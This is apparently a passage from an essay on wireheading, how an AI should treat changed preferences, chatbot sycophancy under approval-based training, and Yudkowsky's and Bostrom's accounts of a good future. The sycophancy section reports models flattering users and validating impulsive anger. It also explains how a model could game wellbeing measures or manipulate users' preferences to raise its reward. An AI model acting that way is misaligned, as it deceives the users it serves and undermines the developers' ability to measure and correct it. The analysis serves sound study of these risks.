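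Sotala starts from the fact that the brain has separate systems for wanting and liking. People often feel no urge to do something they know they would enjoy, and they can crave things that give them no pleasure. Sotala says later research showed that the rats that pressed a lever for electric current were stimulating an urge to seek, not pleasure. A surgeon with good enough technology could therefore determine whether a wirehead wants to continue, and could even wire a person to enjoy every minute and still want it to stop.

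Sotala then imagines an "anti-wirehead". A surgeon operates on a man who has refused, rewiring his brain so that he feels excruciating pain and compulsively seeks it again if it stops. The man now prefers his condition, but hardly anyone would conclude that he was wrong to refuse the operation. Sotala infers that approving of a change to the brain afterward does not show that the earlier refusal was a mistake.

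Sotala also claims that people can be wrong about what they will like but never about what they want. A commenter objected that someone who refuses sushi, tries it and then eats it all the time was surely mistaken. Another answered that the sushi refuser had wrongly expected to dislike the taste, whereas someone who refuses the wire correctly expects to enjoy it immensely. This answer preserves the comparison, but it also shows that a want can rest on a false belief, so Sotala's general claim is too strong.

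Dai replied that whether an AI should accept a changed preference depends on how it changed. He listed eight ways a preference can change and thought an AI should accept three of them: working out a logical consequence, learning new evidence and correcting an earlier error in reasoning. It should reject changes that come from new errors or brain damage. Forgetting, deliberate modification of the brain and anything else would depend on the case. Learning how wireheading feels counts as new evidence. The same distinction resolves the case of the anti-wirehead. If the AI asked whether he would want the agony if he knew how it felt, he would plainly say no. He would say yes only after the rewiring, which Dai considered closer to brain damage.

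Sotala doubted that the AI could supply this evidence. People already know in the abstract that the wire would feel better than anything else. They lack the feeling itself, and a memory of it would be only a partial substitute. Someone who remembers great happiness may feel longing, bitterness or nothing much, depending on what else the memory brings to mind. He expected that adding such a memory to a simulated person would not change their preferences.

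Dai then offered a simpler case. You are choosing between two flavours of ice cream you have never tasted, and you pick the red one because you like red. An AI tells you that you would choose the blue one if you knew how they tasted. Dai thought you would surely switch. Sotala agreed that he would, but said that his underlying preference, for the ice cream that tastes best, had not changed. Someone who wanted the best ice cream *as long as it was not blue* would keep the red. In the same way, someone who wants the best life that does not come from a wire has no reason to change her mind when she hears how good the wire is. Dai had also pointed out that people who know the wire feels "best" still don't know how good that is. Sotala granted that the full information might sway some people, but doubted it would sway many.

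The example therefore needs a third rating, the one the woman would give if she knew how the wire felt but it had not changed what she seeks. If that rating were 3, the 10 she gives once wired would come mostly from the rewiring, and the AI should ignore it. If it were 9, Dai would be right that her 2 came mostly from ignorance. But perhaps no one can give this rating, because the current may shape her wants while it is on, and once it is off she has only the memory. An AI that extrapolated her preferences would have to guess the rating, and its guess would depend on which changes its designers had classed as learning.

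One commenter suggested rating each option by both present and later values and taking the lower rating. That gives the wire 2 and the job 7, but leaves the cello at 4. Another commenter pointed out that such ratings have no fixed scale. Dividing all of a person's ratings by 100 doesn't change her preferences, but it makes hers the lower rating every time.

Asking a person's permission before changing her preferences is a more practical safeguard. A commenter called rwallace said that rewiring his brain would be acceptable only if he had given informed consent beforehand. Dai replied that he had never proposed forcing anyone, and had meant only that people who have not tried the wire should be less sure they would refuse it. But consent does not settle what an AI should aim for on people's behalf. As Sotala noted, the anti-wirehead is a problem for the consent test too, because he would refuse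 the operation that would end his agony.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

AI companies already train chatbots partly on what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they prefer. This can encourage sycophancy, which is undeserved agreement or flattery.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in the usual tests, and users in a small trial liked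 it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in all eleven leading models they tested. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models, including GPT-4o. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that a poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

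They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of what they had done. People who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher and said they were more likely to come back. "Dependence" in the title refers to little more than this trust and willingness to return after one conversation. The study had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from the criticism the other group received. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral answers because people often took them as agreement.

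In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral model, and followed people for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic model became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, although they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate test, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one. Most of those who chose it gave no sign of wanting flattery itself, and tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

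Wanting and liking can also diverge in ordinary conversations with an AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model so that it sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cooler ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. The month of conversations had no detectable benefit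 for their psychological or social health.

People also act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, randomly assigning them to discuss either a personal problem (health, career or relationships) or, as a control, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. More than 60% followed even the highest-stakes advice. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

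The advice did not make people measurably better off. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the difference had gone. People who followed the advice reported greater wellbeing than people who ignored it, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. Participants reported their own behaviour after a single conversation, and a filter removed harmful answers, so Luettgau and colleagues' results do not show what months of unfiltered use would do. They are evidence that people will follow an AI's advice whether or not it helps them.

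All this is far from wireheading. The effects on people's social lives are small, users can stop whenever they like, and the advice study did not find extra pleasure. The closest comparison is the forged satisfaction survey, in which approval rises without the benefit it normally indicates. The training reward is also different. A user gives a thumbs-up right after an answer, based on the preferences she already has, so a model can get one by flattering those preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues suggest that the preferences still shift as a side effect. If a company instead rewarded the model for satisfying the preferences users have next month, the model could get more reward by shifting them.

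### Training for long-term wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their immediate approval. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. One comforting answer may be fine, but several weeks of such answers can keep the user from facing the truth, and rating each answer separately would not reveal this harm.

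The provider would contact consenting users days or weeks later to ask whether they regretted a decision, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards a goal. Researchers could add established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Because this is slow and expensive, Anderson and colleagues also suggest cheaper signals for training. A provider could score each answer for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. It could also train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out.

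An AI could game all of these measures. It could add a stock sentence about the other person's perspective to every answer, or learn which conversations the second model overrates. Follow-up surveys are harder to game, but users complete them after the AI has had weeks to influence them, so they have the same weakness as Hibbard's first formula. A chatbot could reduce regret by helping people make better decisions, but also by convincing them they had been right all along, which is roughly what the sycophantic model did in the study by Cheng and colleagues. It could increase the progress they report by talking them into easier goals.

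Anderson and colleagues recognise that optimising a substitute for wellbeing can fail to improve wellbeing itself, and they want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. But a provider would need a way to measure manipulation as well as wellbeing. To avoid paternalism, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the AI acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and overrule it when it pushes back.

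That choice could also make the measures harder to game. A user who asks for a coach can say at the start what she wants to achieve, and the provider can later judge the result against that goal, using facts where possible. If she wanted to reconcile with her sister, the provider could check whether they are speaking again, not whether she now feels she was right to stay away. It would also help to ask which of her desires she wants to have. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Like Hibbard's second formula, however, goals set in advance would count against the AI whenever a user changed her mind for a good reason.

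The measures are safer for checking an AI than for training it, because an AI gains much less by distorting a score it isn't trained on. Anderson and colleagues would begin with evaluation and use the follow-ups for training only after validating them. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) are similarly cautious in *Optimising for Flourishing*. Their index combines people's reports with behavioural and administrative data, and it does not let gains in one part of life hide serious losses in another. They say it is not ready to be used alone as an AI's reward.

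OpenAI's experience suggests that written rules are not enough either. Its Model Spec, the company's guidelines for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not included that work in its release checks. After the rollback, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. Under that policy, the testers who thought the April update felt slightly off could have stopped it, even though users liked it.

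## What a good future needs besides pleasure: Fun Theory and Deep Utopia

Designers who want to check what an AI has learned about people's values need some idea of what a good future would contain. A list of evils to remove doesn't describe what people would do once the evils were gone. Yudkowsky tried to describe this in *Fun Theory*, a sequence of essays from December 2008 and January 2009, which he presents as part of his case that human values are complex. Fifteen years later, Bostrom took up the same question and gave pleasure a much larger place in his answer.

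### Challenge and novelty

In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky extends the familiar prediction that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games to avoid boredom. Games also take effort, so people would get programs to help them play. If the aim is to collect points, designers might as well make the games easier instead, and eventually everyone would stare forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". He concludes that the future should replace bad work with better work rather than abolish work.

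Some goals matter only for their outcome. A researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should buy it if someone offers it for thirty dollars, because the patients' suffering outweighs any satisfaction she would get from finding it herself. But a goal like this gives nobody anything to do once it is achieved. Yudkowsky thinks a very long life also needs goals that are good to pursue, such as winning a race. The other runners must be real, and the runner must use her own strength and be conscious of the race. She must also have a real chance of losing, meaning that nobody has picked the winner, even if physics determines the result.

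A reader objected that memories are part of the brain's present state, so the state of the world after the race already includes whatever the race was worth. But a machine could implant the memory of a race that never happened, and the runner's brain would look the same as if she had run it. Anyone who thinks the runner has missed something in that case values the race as well as the memory.

Challenges might also run out. *Complex Novelty* (2008) takes its example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man called Peer lives as software. Peer has spent 67 years studying the brain, written over three hundred comic operas and proved new results in group theory. Now his software has given him a passion for woodwork, and he has happily carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying. Peer is completely satisfied, but the last leg taught him nothing new.

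Learning is fun, but it leaves fewer new things to learn. A novice's first Rubik's Cube teaches her that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and her second teaches her much less. A cleverer person learns faster and so should run out sooner, but Yudkowsky answers that she can also understand more. A chimpanzee never tires of the ideas in the cube because it never grasps them. As a mind grows, some problems become too easy to enjoy, but some impossible ones become merely difficult. The number of problems a mind of size $N$ can represent grows as $2^N$. Even if the number of enjoyable ones grew only as $N^2$, Yudkowsky thinks no one could bear to stay at one level long enough to finish them all.

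Even a vast supply of problems could be dull. Yudkowsky cites the Busy Beaver problem as evidence that deep insights won't run out. The problem is to find the longest time a program of a given size can run before it stops. No single procedure can solve this for every size, so slightly larger programs seem to keep behaving in new ways. He calls this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, and admits that people might not want to spend eternity studying such programs.

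Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that an AI won't provide variety by default just because every agent has to explore to find better ways of doing things. An AI that wanted only paperclips would look for better methods until the search was no longer worthwhile, then use the best one over and over. People want novelty for its own sake, though not in everything. They don't want to get bored with breathing, or with learning from evidence. Yudkowsky counts boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value.

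One commenter asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and may want a new car for the status rather than for anything it teaches them. Another commenter pointed to people who enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. They have a point. An AI that gave everyone the amount of novelty Yudkowsky prefers would make some people's lives worse, so an AI would have to learn how much novelty each person wants.

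### Help from a much stronger agent

A powerful AI could also spoil a challenge through the way it helps. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), an AI is meant to ensure that a woman makes at least \$1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn \$999,750 and gives her the other \$250. Although she seems to have done nearly everything herself, her work made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given her the whole million if she had done nothing. A second AI that gave her a million at the start and left the rest to her would help her far more and control her life less. She would have \$1,000,000 if she did nothing and \$1,999,750 if she did the same work.

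Yudkowsky worries that this makes the value of help depend on the AI's reasoning, since two AIs could give her the same \$250 for different reasons. A commenter suggested a simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if she had worked harder or less hard.

Yudkowsky's own proposal is that the AI should give people a world with better rules and then not intervene. The rules would work like gravity, which makes no exceptions, but which people can understand and allow for when they design an aeroplane. If the rules are stable and understandable, people can plan their own futures. Knowing that nobody will step in also makes them less likely to stop trying, as some children of very rich parents do.

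Yudkowsky applies a similar standard to fiction in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). Iain M. Banks's novels describe the Culture, a society run by superintelligent machines called Minds, where healthy, beautiful people can have almost anything they want. Its citizens justify their comfortable lives by the good works the Culture does for less advanced civilisations, though the Minds could do this work better and faster themselves. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch with little help from the four children who accompany him. In his view, people who are given "cute little roles" to supply meaning are no longer the main characters in their own history.

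He would therefore prefer the first superintelligence not to be conscious, if that is possible, and would let humans gradually grow into Minds themselves. A commenter replied that at least one of six billion people would want to grow as fast as possible, and everyone else would then be overshadowed by a former human. The AI could prevent this only by holding that person back. Making the AI unconscious also doesn't give anyone a job, because people's work is just as unnecessary if a machine that feels nothing can do it better.

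### A hundred and seven precautions

Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* is about an AI that gets most of this right. Its maker tells it to make people happy and adds 107 precautions. It doesn't want to lie, arrange people's lives for them or tamper with their minds. After becoming superintelligent in about three hours, it makes everyone young and protects them from violence. It also calculates that men and women can never make each other as happy as purpose-built partners could, so it creates these partners and sends all the men to Mars with theirs and all the women somewhere far away with theirs. Stephen Grass, a happily married man, wakes up beside his new partner and learns that he will not see his wife or daughter for a very long time. One precaution makes the AI shut down once 90% of humanity wants it dead. Humanity reaches that threshold within minutes of his waking, but the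 AI's changes remain.

By the standards of the essays, Stephen's new world does well. He and his neighbours must rebuild science and industry by their own efforts, and the AI has gone and can't interfere. His companion is a conscious person. One reader thought the quest to reunite the sexes would give people something worthwhile to strive for. But the AI has broken people's promises to one another without asking them. It knew they would object and could predict every argument Stephen would make, but its list did not include their objecting.

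In *Seq Rerun Failed Utopia 42*, a later online discussion, one reader describes the recurring theme of Yudkowsky's fiction as a friendly AI that is "almost (but not quite) right". Another complains that Stephen never mentions a female colleague or friend, so women seem to exist only as romantic partners. This is fair, and such friendships would have given him more reasons to hate what the AI did. The story is most persuasive as a warning about goals that people write by hand, because an AI trying to learn what people value would treat the objections of nine people in ten as overwhelming evidence that it had made a mistake.

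### Deep redundancy

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and use its technology wisely, and that nobody needs human labour any more. He compares people in this future to a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure, and asks what the dog would do with it.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes the form of lectures given over one week by a fictional, older Bostrom. According to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton's review, Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work. Bostrom thinks a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could deal with this, and he gives historical examples of such cultures. In deep redundancy, AI makes human effort unnecessary for every practical purpose, including self-improvement. People wouldn't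 need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept and an AI could edit new knowledge and skills directly into their brains. Many of the hobbies that replace paid work would then lose part of their point.

Raising children is a harder case than climbing a mountain the hard way, because the harm would fall on the child rather than on the person making the choice. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's example of an ideal robot nanny, which is emotionally responsive and even has the right flaws. If such nannies existed, parents who looked after their children themselves would always be doing them some harm.

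A commenter on *Complex Novelty* had raised the same problem in 2008. Once people can copy insights from one brain to another, learning need not take any effort, and anyone who still learns the slow way wins no victory, because they are only pretending that the quick way does not exist. Yudkowsky's race requires both effort and victory, so on his own account an AI that can edit brains would take much of the fun out of learning.

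### Five defences

Bostrom responds with what he calls "five rings of defence", according to The Independent. An experience machine would also provide some of them. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out that Nozick's machine only plays back experiences, so the customer has no real relationships, achievements or autonomy. A more sophisticated machine could respond to her choices, as a video game does, and would give her more of these.

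Either machine could supply the first defence, pleasure, in full. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss wireheading, because drugs and pornography are poor guides to what a safe and well-designed version would be like. Alexander imagines a walk through the woods at sunrise that combines the joy of a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity, followed by a different kind of bliss in the afternoon. The technology could also produce an overwhelming feeling that life is meaningful. In Alexander's worst case, people would find nothing else to do but would still have perfect bliss.

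The second defence is the texture of experience, meaning what an experience contains besides pleasure. People with enhanced minds could appreciate quantum physics, or works of art far beyond anything humans can follow now. An experience machine could supply much of this, since someone who follows a valid proof inside it still understands the proof. But the machine could also produce the *feeling* of understanding a proof when there is none, and its user would not know the difference.

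The third defence is activities that people do for their own sake, such as walking the dog or drinking tea. Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be as valuable as one drunk a century earlier. The number is probably a deliberate joke, since it is one more than the number of Peer's table legs. Yudkowsky objected that Peer would learn nothing from the next leg, but people don't drink tea to learn from it. Drinking tea also leaves most of the day free, while Peer does little except carve. Nozick's machine could not supply the third defence, because its user does nothing. The responsive machine could supply part of it, since its user could play a real game of chess but could not walk a real dog.

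The fourth defence is artificial purpose, meaning goals that people or an AI set up to have something to strive for. A helicopter can already take people up Everest, yet climbers don't think this makes the climb pointless. The responsive machine could set demanding tasks too, but whether its users achieved anything would depend on what they believed. A woman who wins what she knows is a game has done what she set out to do, but she hasn't if she thinks she has saved a real city. Some climbers may feel that the ascent counts only if they could die, and for them Bostrom briefly suggests zones where the AI would not rescue anyone. Alexander liked this idea best, but asked what should happen to a climber who changes her mind while lying in a crevasse.

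The fifth, social and cultural entanglement, covers things that matter partly because of who does them. An AI could make a better scarf than you can, but not one that you knitted for your sister. Only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her wish that they remember her, and no robot can keep a religious fast on a believer's behalf. This is the best answer to deep redundancy, because an AI cannot do these things better than the people involved. It may even apply to the nanny example, if part of what a child wants is to be with its own parents. An experience machine could supply much of this if many people entered it together, since they could still look after one another inside, but it could supply none of it if it surrounded one person with mindless characters.

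Peter McCluskey, in *Book Review*, notes that much of Bostrom's book is about such social sources of purpose. He objects that Bostrom is thinking of people like himself, academics in rich Western countries, and barely discusses the Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. People who live for millions of years may stop caring about purpose. Bostrom also assumes that human nature will have become completely malleable, so an AI could remove the wish for purpose instead of fulfilling it.

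### Meaning and its price

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. Bostrom accepts that, on this theory, the lives of people in a deep utopia would lack a necessary ingredient of meaning, since the AI would do everything better and they could not produce any value. According to Hammerton, Bostrom replies that people could still be virtuous and could love and appreciate the good things around them, with better opportunities to do so than we have now, and asks why that would not be enough. Bostrom's own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows a life to be meaningful without producing anything good.

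The reply works better for utopia than for the experience machine, because people in utopia would admire a world that really was good, while someone in Nozick's machine might love friends who don't exist. But Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory systematically against its rivals. Someone who agrees with Metz has learned only that another plausible theory gives a happier answer.

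Hammerton's more serious criticism is that Bostrom suggests intense pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning, but never explains how to weigh one against the other, so nobody can tell whether the exchange is worth making. The surveys on Nozick's machine leave the trade-off between pleasure and reality just as unclear. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes a reviewer who complains that after a long build-up the book's lecturer runs out of time on page 427 and leaves his question unanswered.

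Alexander doubts that the purposes would survive, and he finds some of them gimmicky. For readers who insist on making a difference to somebody, one solution in the book is for person A to pledge to be sad unless person B climbs Everest. B then has a reason to climb, and A has the satisfaction of giving B a purpose. But A would be creating real sadness only so that B could remove it. Alexander thinks a sporting event that a whole community cares about would be a more natural version.

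But he isn't sure that sport would last either. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much anyone would lift after a year on a given programme. The few people with the best genes would then compete on how closely they followed the best programme. If one of them missed a session to attend his mother's funeral, the other would win. Team games would be harder to predict, but if people had robot bodies, the richest player could buy the best one.

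Perfect prediction would spoil the suspense, but training would still have a point because the computer's forecast depends on whether the athlete trains. She still decides how much she will lift, and by Yudkowsky's standard the contest is still real as long as nobody has chosen the winner. Most marathon runners today know they will not win. Alexander's objection is much stronger against professional sport, which needs spectators who don't know the result.

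### Whether an arranged purpose is real

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree most clearly about pleasure. Bostrom thinks a life of varied bliss would be very good even without purpose, and he offers the other four defences for people who want more. Yudkowsky considers the same life in *High Challenge* and says he does not wish to become a "happy blob". He thinks a civilisation that gave up novelty for bliss would have lost most of what made its future worth having. Neither gives an argument that should persuade someone who feels the opposite, because Yudkowsky appeals openly to what he wants and Bostrom to how good the bliss would be.

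Yudkowsky and Bostrom are closer on artificial purpose than Yudkowsky's remark about cute little roles suggests. Yudkowsky objects to the Culture's good works because the Minds could do them better, and people who need rescuing should get the best help available. That objection doesn't apply to climbing Everest, because nobody needs the climber's help. But he also complains that the Culture's games have no lasting consequences for the players' lives, and many of Bostrom's examples have the same problem. The zones without rescue avoid it because people can die there, but this means letting people die for the sake of a purpose.

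Alexander goes further and suggests that people tired of utopia could enter an experience machine and live as Napoleon for a century, with little or no memory of their former lives. Their struggles would feel completely real. Yudkowsky would presumably ask whether the soldiers were conscious, because conscious soldiers would be people created to suffer for Napoleon's entertainment, and if they were not conscious, he would have nobody to lead.

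The test from *Free to Optimize* applies to all these purposes, whoever arranged them. An AI can design a mountain, choose its height to suit the climber and still leave reaching the top up to her. But if the AI would secretly have steadied her whenever she slipped, it had guaranteed her success, even if she never slipped.
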